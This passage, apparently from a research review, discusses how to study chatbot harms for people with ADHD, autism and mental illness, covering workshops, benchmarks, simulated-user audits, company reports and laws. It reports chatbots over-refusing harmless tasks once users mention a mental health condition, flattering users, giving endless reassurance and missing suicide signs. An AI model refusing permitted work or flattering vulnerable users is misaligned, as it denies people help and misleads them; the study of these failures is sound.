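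Twelve of the 36 places go to people who have given up on chatbots or never wanted one. The researchers recruit through clinics and support groups, and the advertisement mentions planning and daily life before AI. Jeon and colleagues required participants to use chatbots every week, but not necessarily for mental health. One participant had deliberately never used ChatGPT for mental health because he found its advice "one-size-fits-all", and a group of enthusiasts would not have included him.

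The researchers pay everyone at the start. *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Self-Management* (Yoo, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a later account of the Zenny study, reports that participants received $25 near the beginning of the session, however long they stayed, so anyone who became upset could leave without losing money. Jeon and colleagues paid $180 for two days. Participants in the workshops on peer support for emergency workers, described in *Co‐Designing Lived Experience Guide Support for First Responder Mental Health*, received AU$448 a day plus travel. Paying 36 people $30 an hour for two and a half hours would cost $2,700, which is little compared with the cost of a 1,470-person trial designed around the wrong questions.

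The first session might run like this:

| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | Welcome, and how to take a break, leave or get help |
| 10–30 | Everyone lists what chatbots have done for them, good and bad |
| 30–40 | Break |
| 40–60 | Everyone tries a current chatbot |
| 60–70 | Break |
| 70–90 | People add to their lists and rank them privately |

Participants get the timetable and questions a few days ahead and a reminder on the morning of the workshop. They can write, draw, speak to the group or talk to a facilitator alone. This choice matters for autistic people who prefer text and for anyone with ADHD who loses a thought while waiting to speak.

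The researchers also need a plan for distress. When one of Zenny's participants became agitated while talking about family, the interviewer paused, checked whether the participant was comfortable continuing and reminded them where to find support. The people interviewed for *A Conditional Companion* (2026), who use chatbots for mental health support, knew which numbers to ring and had time at the end to talk about how the interview had gone. A clinician should be available throughout the ADHD workshops and phone anyone who leaves early.

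Workshop participants list their experiences before they hear anything about risks. If a facilitator opens with a talk on chatbot addiction, addiction will probably top their lists. For this reason, Jeon and colleagues saved their own list of problematic chatbot behaviour for the second day.

A workshop can itself change what participants think. *Bridging the Cognitive Gap* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 90-minute session for 35 residents of an American retirement community. Participants spent half an hour learning how language models work, watched a demonstration of a chatbot for finding out about events and meals, and then tried it for 45 minutes. Among the 25 people who answered the same survey questions before and after, understanding of why the chatbot gave its answers rose by 0.93 points on a five-point scale, but trust in AI did not rise significantly.

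The before-and-after questions are worth copying, because researchers can use them to measure how far the session itself has shifted people's opinions. The chatbot's average usability score of 61 out of 100 would hide the fact that scores fell with age and people over 80 had the most trouble.

When the ADHD groups try a chatbot, people can bring a task of their own or choose one from a list. Jeon and colleagues asked participants what "another young person of color" might ask, so they could draw on their own lives without admitting to anything. The researchers also used university accounts that did not store the chats or use them to train models. The ADHD team should do the same, because participants may type in details they later regret sharing.

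To rank the benefits and harms, each person scores every one twice, for how much it matters and how often it happens. They score privately so that the most confident speaker doesn't decide the order. The researchers should not simply add up the scores. If 35 people complain about nagging reminders and one person with both ADHD and OCD says the chatbot kept answering her fears about contamination, the harm she describes will rank last. Any harm that even one person calls severe should therefore stay on the list.

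A month later, the researchers return with the old and new questionnaires. They show which suggestions they adopted, which they rejected and why. Lawn and colleagues took their draft conclusions back to the ten members, who suggested only a few changes. Lawn's team also named members as co-authors.

### What small groups miss

A harm will come up in a workshop only if someone there has experienced it. If it affects one user in ten and the participants are a random sample, a group of six has a 47% chance of including an affected person (1 − 0.9⁶). Six such groups, or 36 people, have a 98% chance. For a harm that affects one user in 100, 36 people have a 30% chance.

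Real participants are not a random sample. Recent workshops often include few neurodivergent people, or only one kind:

- Five autistic adults took part in a 90-minute session for *Designing Social Robots for Social-Cognition Training with Autistic Adults* (2026). All were men, and none were paid. The team included an autistic researcher.
- Three of the 12 participants in a workshop on AI in shared homes had ADHD, by their own account (*Plural Voices, Single Agent* (2025)).
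- One of the 19 people who gave their details after an Australian series of workshops on a mental health chatbot was neurodivergent, according to Poulsen, Hickie and colleagues (2026), in *Young people’s perceptions and recommendations for conversational generative artificial intelligence*.

People in crisis are usually missing too. Lo and colleagues excluded anyone who was acutely suicidal or psychotic, which is understandable because a two-hour discussion of chatbots could make someone who is ill worse. But some of Lawn and colleagues' members argued that shielding people with mental health problems from every risk is a form of discrimination. One solution is to invite people who have recovered from an episode and, separately, relatives who were there, because someone may not remember a manic week accurately.

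Participants also can't report harms they don't notice. Zenny's participants rarely mentioned biased answers, which experts often warn about. Someone who made a bad decision because a chatbot flattered them may list its encouragement as a benefit. Jeon and colleagues' participants wanted to tell chatbots more about their backgrounds and rarely discussed how this would affect their privacy, but privacy was a major theme among Zenny's participants. The two studies had 13 and 17 participants, and a researcher who read only one would get a different idea of what users worry about depending on which one it was.

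Another danger is tokenism, which means inviting people for appearances when the decisions have already been made. Readers can check for it by looking for decisions that changed, and Lawn and colleagues name several. Chen and colleagues spoke to three residents and two board members before building their chatbot, but most residents first saw it when it was already working, so the workshop was closer to a user test combined with a lesson.

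There is little evidence that workshops change the products people use. One of the better examples comes from Poulsen and colleagues, whose 32 participants tried Mia, a chatbot originally built for mental health professionals, and asked how it reached its conclusions. The team added an introduction to how Mia works and a display of how much information it has about the user, and renamed its "recommendations" as "personal experiments". The changes address participants' requests, but only a trial could show whether they make anyone better off. None of these teams can redesign ChatGPT, which most people use.

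### Turning a remark into a prediction

Researchers can use a workshop remark in a trial if they turn it into a testable prediction. They have to decide what the chatbot would do differently, what they would measure, and which group they expect to benefit or be harmed.

Take the complaint that chatbots give advice before asking about the person. A chatbot that asks three questions first might give advice that people are more likely to follow. But someone with ADHD may lose patience by the second question and close the app, which is why the man with the expenses claim allowed only one. The researchers could randomly assign people to a chatbot that asks three questions or one that asks none, and check a week later whether they had done the first step it suggested. The results might look like this:

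| | No questions | Three questions |
|---|---|---|
| People without ADHD who did the step | 40% | 50% |
| People with ADHD who did the step | 40% | 30% |
| Everyone, if the groups are equal in size | 40% | 40% |

These figures are invented, but they show why researchers have to specify the group in their prediction. With about 740 people, half of them with ADHD, they would have 80% power to detect a difference in how the questions affect the two groups.

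Because the workshop came first, the researchers could predict the direction of the difference before collecting any data, which is the first item on the ICEMAN checklist. If people with ADHD benefited from the questions as much as everyone else, the prediction would be wrong and developers could add the questions for everyone.

Developers could test a response to the Hong Kong complaint by replacing the sudden screen of hotlines with a short question, such as "Do you mean you're thinking about ending your life?", and showing the hotlines if the person says yes or doesn't answer. If this addresses the complaint, fewer people should abandon the conversation. The researchers would also have to count the people in danger who typed "no", because missing some of them could be worse than annoying people with the hotline screen.

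## How are chatbots tested for these groups now, and does any rule require it?

Researchers mostly test chatbots by sending them messages from invented users and having a second AI model score the replies. These tests measure the replies, not whether anyone was better off, and few of them include ADHD. No EU or US law appears to require a company to publish results by diagnosis. The closest equivalent is the evidence that US regulators expect from a company that sells its chatbot as a treatment.

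### Telling the model about the user

NDBench, the benchmark in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, tests whether a chatbot changes its replies when it has information about a user's condition. It works in four steps:

1. The researchers wrote 24 requests in four categories: planning and starting tasks, technical explanations, emotional distress, and "masking bait", in which the user asks how to seem more normal.
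2. They wrote four user profiles, for ADHD, autism, dyslexia, and autism with ADHD. Each lists traits and preferences, such as how much detail the person wants.
3. They sent the requests to two models, a chat version of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with three levels of instruction. At the first level, the model got no information about the user. At the second, it got the profile. At the third, it got the profile and four rules: organise the reply with headings or lists, break tasks into steps, don't advise masking, and acknowledge the person's experience briefly before giving practical advice.
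4. Two AI models scored every reply on six measures, including advice to mask and stereotyping.

Two models, three levels, four profiles and 24 requests make 576 replies. The 192 baseline replies come from only 48 different inputs, because the four versions of each request are identical without a profile.

The table shows the average score for advice to mask, from 0 (none) to 4:

| Information given to the model | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
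|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Profile only | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Profile and rules | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Stating the profile made almost no difference. Adding the rules cut the score by 36% for GPT-5 and 44% for Claude. Elsewhere the paper gives 0.40 and 0.29 for the bottom row, which would mean the rules cut both scores by about half.

In one request, a user whose boss keeps telling them to "read the room" asks how to force themselves to act more normal. Without a profile, both models gave tips for behaving like everyone else in meetings. With the rules, both rejected the idea of acting normal and offered ways to work out what the boss meant. Many autistic people would prefer the second reply. But NDBench counts any advice to mask as harmful, even when the person wants it because they are about to lose their job.

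The two AI judges reached the paper's minimum agreement score of 0.67 on only two of the six measures, with 0.81 for advice to mask and 0.70 for how well the reply acknowledged the user's feelings. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Agreement was close to 0 for stereotyping, refusing to help and treating the condition as an illness, and −0.70 for talking down to the user. The paper suggests that these harms were rare, because the judges gave low ratings throughout, but those ratings are weak evidence that talking down is rare when the judges can't agree on what counts as it.

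The rules also made replies about 22% longer and added two headings on average. The man with the overdue expenses claim, who wanted only the first step, might find that worse. No neurodivergent person rated the replies or helped to write the rules. Newer models have replaced the two tested, but the researchers published their prompts and code, so anyone can repeat the test.

### Judging a reply with the user in view

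A reviewer who didn't know about the boy's OCD would find nothing wrong with any single answer about his mole. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) measured how much this kind of background matters in health and financial advice. They wrote 48 questions based on Reddit posts and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another OpenAI model, o3, then scored each answer's safety from 1 to 7, once without the client's profile and once with it.

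When the judge had no client profile, the typical answer scored 5, or "safe". When the judge had the profile, scores for the same answers fell to 3, or "somewhat unsafe", for highly vulnerable clients. Scores for health advice to moderately vulnerable clients fell to 4. Scores for clients with low vulnerability stayed the same or rose, so the judge was not marking down every answer that came with a profile.

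To test whether people could avoid the problem by telling the chatbot more about themselves, the researchers added one, three or five personal facts to each question. With five facts, scores for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, but remained about a point below the score from a judge that hadn't seen the profile. Using the facts professionals thought most relevant or the ones users said they would be most likely to share made no significant difference, and the two lists were nearly the same.

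No experts checked o3's scores, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Kempermann and colleagues also grouped people by vulnerability, not by diagnosis. The same method could work for diagnoses. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) offers a suitable definition, under which a reply is unsafe for a specific user if it is safe for the general population but puts a particular group at risk.

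### Simulated users

Harm like that in the mole example builds up over an evening, so some researchers test chatbots by having an AI model play the user for a whole conversation. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play people with depression, psychosis, mania, OCD or a strong fear of abandonment. Each simulated person had one of six aims, such as getting reassurance or help with a risky plan. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations three times with nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges each.

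Replies were most concerning for users with psychosis and mania and least concerning for those with OCD. They got worse as conversations went on. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. The simulated users were trying to provoke bad replies, so the scores can reveal ways that chatbots fail but can't measure how often this happens.

Twenty-seven clinicians also rated a sample of the exchanges. Their ratings matched the AI judge's (a correlation of 0.49) slightly better than they matched each other's (0.41). That supports using an AI judge, but also shows that clinicians often disagree about what a bad reply is.

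The result for OCD is surprising because therapists worry about chatbots giving endless reassurance. The chatbots may have handled these conversations well, or ten exchanges may be too few for the harm to show, given that the boy with the mole asked 25 questions.

The largest of these tests concerns teenagers. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots, based on 106 situations written by clinicians. In one version, an instruction gave the chatbot the user's age and told it to focus on safety and discourage emotional dependence. This reduced failures on the clinicians' safety criteria from 43.3% to 24.9%, and failures involving emotional dependence from 54% to 15%. But chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time, and to self-harm almost 75% of the time, in conversations where these came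 up.

As with NDBench, the instruction worked best on behaviour it named and did much less when the chatbot first had to recognise that something was wrong. A company that published only the overall rate would report an improvement and leave out the most dangerous failures.

Without the instruction, failures involving diagnosis, medication and drugs rose by 10 to 12 percentage points when the simulated teenager pushed back against a refusal. Mock and colleagues compared topics and behaviour, not diagnoses. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) tests companion apps such as Replika using simulated users with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder and eating disorders. None of these three studies simulates a user with ADHD or autism.

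### Could an AI model play someone with ADHD?

A model told to act like a person with ADHD might produce a stereotype. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, had five models play students with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD traits and fill in a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. The simulated students with high levels averaged 30.2, and their scores varied little (standard deviation 1.8). Those with moderate levels averaged 18.0. But models told only "You are a student" averaged 18.2, so their ordinary student had about as many ADHD traits as one with a moderate level.

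The simulated student with high ADHD traits also showed them less as a conversation went on. AI observers' ratings of those traits fell by 4 points over nine turns of free chat with a friend, but barely fell when the student answered fixed questions about lectures, group work and homework. The free chat may have moved on to subjects where ADHD was less visible. Either way, a simulated user who seems calm and organised by the ninth turn could make a chatbot look safer than it is for someone with ADHD. The researchers did not compare their simulated students with real people who have ADHD.

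A simulation based on a real person may be more accurate. In *Large Language Models as simulative agents for neurodivergent adult psychometric profiles*, Chiappone, Marocco and Milano (2026) gave 26 Italian adults a written interview with 29 open questions, then had two models answer ADHD and autism questionnaires as each person would. The models came closer to people's own answers than random responses did, but that is a weak test. They were less accurate on one of the autism questionnaires, especially about attention to detail.

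A model has much less information to work with when it is given only a person's group. Chiappone and colleagues cite research showing that models given a group label tend to describe the group as outsiders see it and to ignore differences within it. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) found that models playing survey respondents added nothing beyond what the respondents' demographic details already implied. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) recommend involving people with Down syndrome because stereotypes can come from the training data, the interface and the tone of the replies.

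Simulated users also always reply, so tests that rely on them miss people who quit, such as the woman who stopped opening her planning chatbot because it showed her eleven unfinished plans.

*NeuroDivSim* (Beckefeld and Detjen, 2026) simulates users with fixed formulas instead of having a language model impersonate them. A language model turns a description of a task, such as booking a hotel, into a list of steps that a designer can correct, and the formulas then estimate attention, fatigue and the risk of errors at each step. The booking took 399 simulated seconds with settings based on ADHD and 373 with general settings. The researchers chose those settings from the literature without measuring anyone, so, as they acknowledge, the 26-second difference only reflects their assumptions. They offer the tool, which covers screens and forms but not conversations, as a way for designers to think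 through a design before testing it with people.

Simulated users are therefore most useful for checking for known dangers, such as whether a chatbot encourages a man with bipolar disorder to stop his medication. Researchers still have to ask people with ADHD what they need.

### Should a chatbot know the diagnosis?

A chatbot can't tailor its replies to a condition unless the user mentions it or the chatbot infers it, and both can go wrong. For example, a chatbot guessing from a late-night plan could confuse ADHD with mania.

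Telling a chatbot that you are autistic can make its advice worse. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* compared 345,000 replies from six older models to users who did or did not say they were autistic. When asked whether to accept a social invitation, Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining 74% of the time if the user said they were autistic and 16% of the time if they did not. On average, the six models were about 2.4 times as likely to advise declining when users said they were autistic. The models also steered these users away from dating, confrontation and new experiences.

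The 11 autistic people interviewed for that study disagreed about such advice. One was glad not to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout", while another said, "It's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." Most would still tell a chatbot that they were autistic.

Telling a chatbot about a mental health condition can also make it less willing to help. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave several models 176 harmless tasks, with and without a short note about the user's job and hobbies. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of the tasks without the note, 38.1% with it, and 46.0% when the note also said "I have a mental health condition". Other models changed less, and many of the differences could be due to chance. The tasks were harmless versions of malicious ones, so refusals would probably be rarer for an ordinary task such as an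 expenses claim. More than half of the increase for Opus 4.5 came from mentioning the job and hobbies, which suggests that a model can react to personal details of any kind.

Knowing more about the user can also make a chatbot too willing to help. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) warns that stored personal details can lead a model to treat a harmful request as legitimate.

Some evidence supports describing needs instead of naming a diagnosis. NDBench's rules changed the replies in ways that the profile alone did not, and several of the autistic interviewees preferred to describe relevant traits. One interviewee suggested asking the same question with and without the diagnosis and comparing the answers. A chatbot can also respond to symptoms without a label. *Please Reach Out* (2026) found that how often models recommended professional help depended on how severe the user's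 symptoms were.

But someone who doesn't realise they have OCD can't ask a chatbot to stop reassuring them. Companies would therefore need to test conversations in which the user never mentions a condition but the judge knows about it.

### What companies publish

OpenAI has published some results for users in distress. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, the 2025 post with its estimate of suicidal conversations, it also scored an updated GPT-5 on difficult test conversations:

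| Type of conversation | Replies that met OpenAI's standard | Previous GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 92% | 27% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 91% | 77% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 97% | 50% |

These are large improvements, but OpenAI chose the conversations, set the standard and did the scoring. It picked hard cases, so the figures don't show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

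The categories are also types of crisis, not groups of people. They would not include a man with bipolar disorder who asks for help with a budget while well, or a woman with ADHD still chatting at 2 am. To publish results for people with ADHD, OpenAI would first have to decide what a good reply to them looks like. NDBench was an attempt to do that without asking anyone who has ADHD.

### What the law asks

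The laws that come closest ban certain uses or require a plan for emergencies:

| Law | What it does |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 (applies since February 2025) | Bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation to distort people's behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm |
| Utah (2025) | Requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and restricts the sale of users' data |
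| Illinois (2025) | Bans AI from providing therapy, though licensed therapists can use it for tasks such as administration |
| New York (2025) | Requires companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts with a crisis referral, and to remind users that they are not human |
| California (2026) | Requires companion chatbots to have a published procedure for suicidal thoughts, with extra protections for minors |

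The EU ban is the only one of these that mentions disability. It covers harmful effects as well as harmful intentions, so a regulator would not have to prove that a company intended harm. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that steers people with mental disabilities towards expensive medical products. It is much less clear that a chatbot exploits someone by answering their twenty-fifth question about a mole. The ban doesn't require companies to test for such effects, so a company could break it without knowing.

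California comes closer to requiring data. From July 2027, companies must report every year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That count won't show who the users were or whether the referrals helped.

The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess serious risks to people's mental and physical well-being. Kempermann and colleagues argued in 2025 that the law would probably come to cover ChatGPT, which had 41.3 million EU users that March. They also argued that a company could not assess those risks properly without looking at vulnerable users. The law doesn't mention diagnoses, but it lets approved researchers request data.

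The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition. It had not authorised any generative chatbot for mental health by November 2025, when its advisers met to discuss what evidence such products should need. It authorises a device for a stated use, so a company wanting to sell a chatbot for depression would need evidence from people with depression. ChatGPT's maker doesn't sell it as a treatment, so this requirement doesn't apply to its use by people with depression.

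Regulators distinguish users by age more often than by diagnosis. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) notes that the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry in 2025 into harm to children from companion chatbots, and that the European Commission's research centre began studying young people's chatbot use in July 2026. The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October accuse it of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. A court or a settlement could require testing, but the disability-based lawsuit, brought by a man with bipolar disorder, asks for safeguards and damages.

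### The case against requiring results by diagnosis

Cost is the most obvious objection. The ADHD trial proposed earlier would need 1,470 people and last a year. Similar trials for eight conditions would need 11,760 people, and the company would probably have replaced the model before the trials ended. Smaller companies might give up. When Woebot closed its app in 2025, its founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements.

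Simulated conversations are much cheaper, and Mock and colleagues ran more than 32,000 with the help of 12 clinicians. But a rule that relied on simulations now would reward chatbots for handling a stereotype of ADHD. The simulated users would first have to be checked against real people.

Privacy is a stronger objection to using data from ordinary customers. To report how ChatGPT affects people with bipolar disorder, OpenAI would have to ask users for their diagnoses or guess them from their conversations. Many people would not want a company to have that information, even for a good purpose. The objection doesn't apply to simulated users, and it applies much less to trial volunteers if the researchers keep the diagnoses and don't share them with the company.

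The third danger is that companies would withdraw support. A company with a bad published score for OCD could improve its chatbot, but it would be easier to stop the chatbot from discussing worries with anyone who mentions OCD. The woman with both OCD and ADHD might then lose help with her expenses claim as well. Participants in *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in mental health conversations, said that refusals went against what they had come to expect from the chatbot, and they wanted to know its limits in advance.

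Illinois has banned AI therapy, but this strict rule doesn't stop people there from telling ChatGPT about a panic attack. After the ban, the makers of Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support, complained to users in Illinois that the state had banned apps like theirs while leaving unregulated chatbots alone.

A narrower rule would avoid much of this. It could require companies to publish results from a shared set of test conversations written with people who have each condition, so they would not need any customer's diagnosis. For each condition, companies would report how often the chatbot gave a harmful reply and how often it refused a harmless request. The refusal rate would rise if a company reduced harmful replies to people with OCD by having its chatbot refuse to talk to them.
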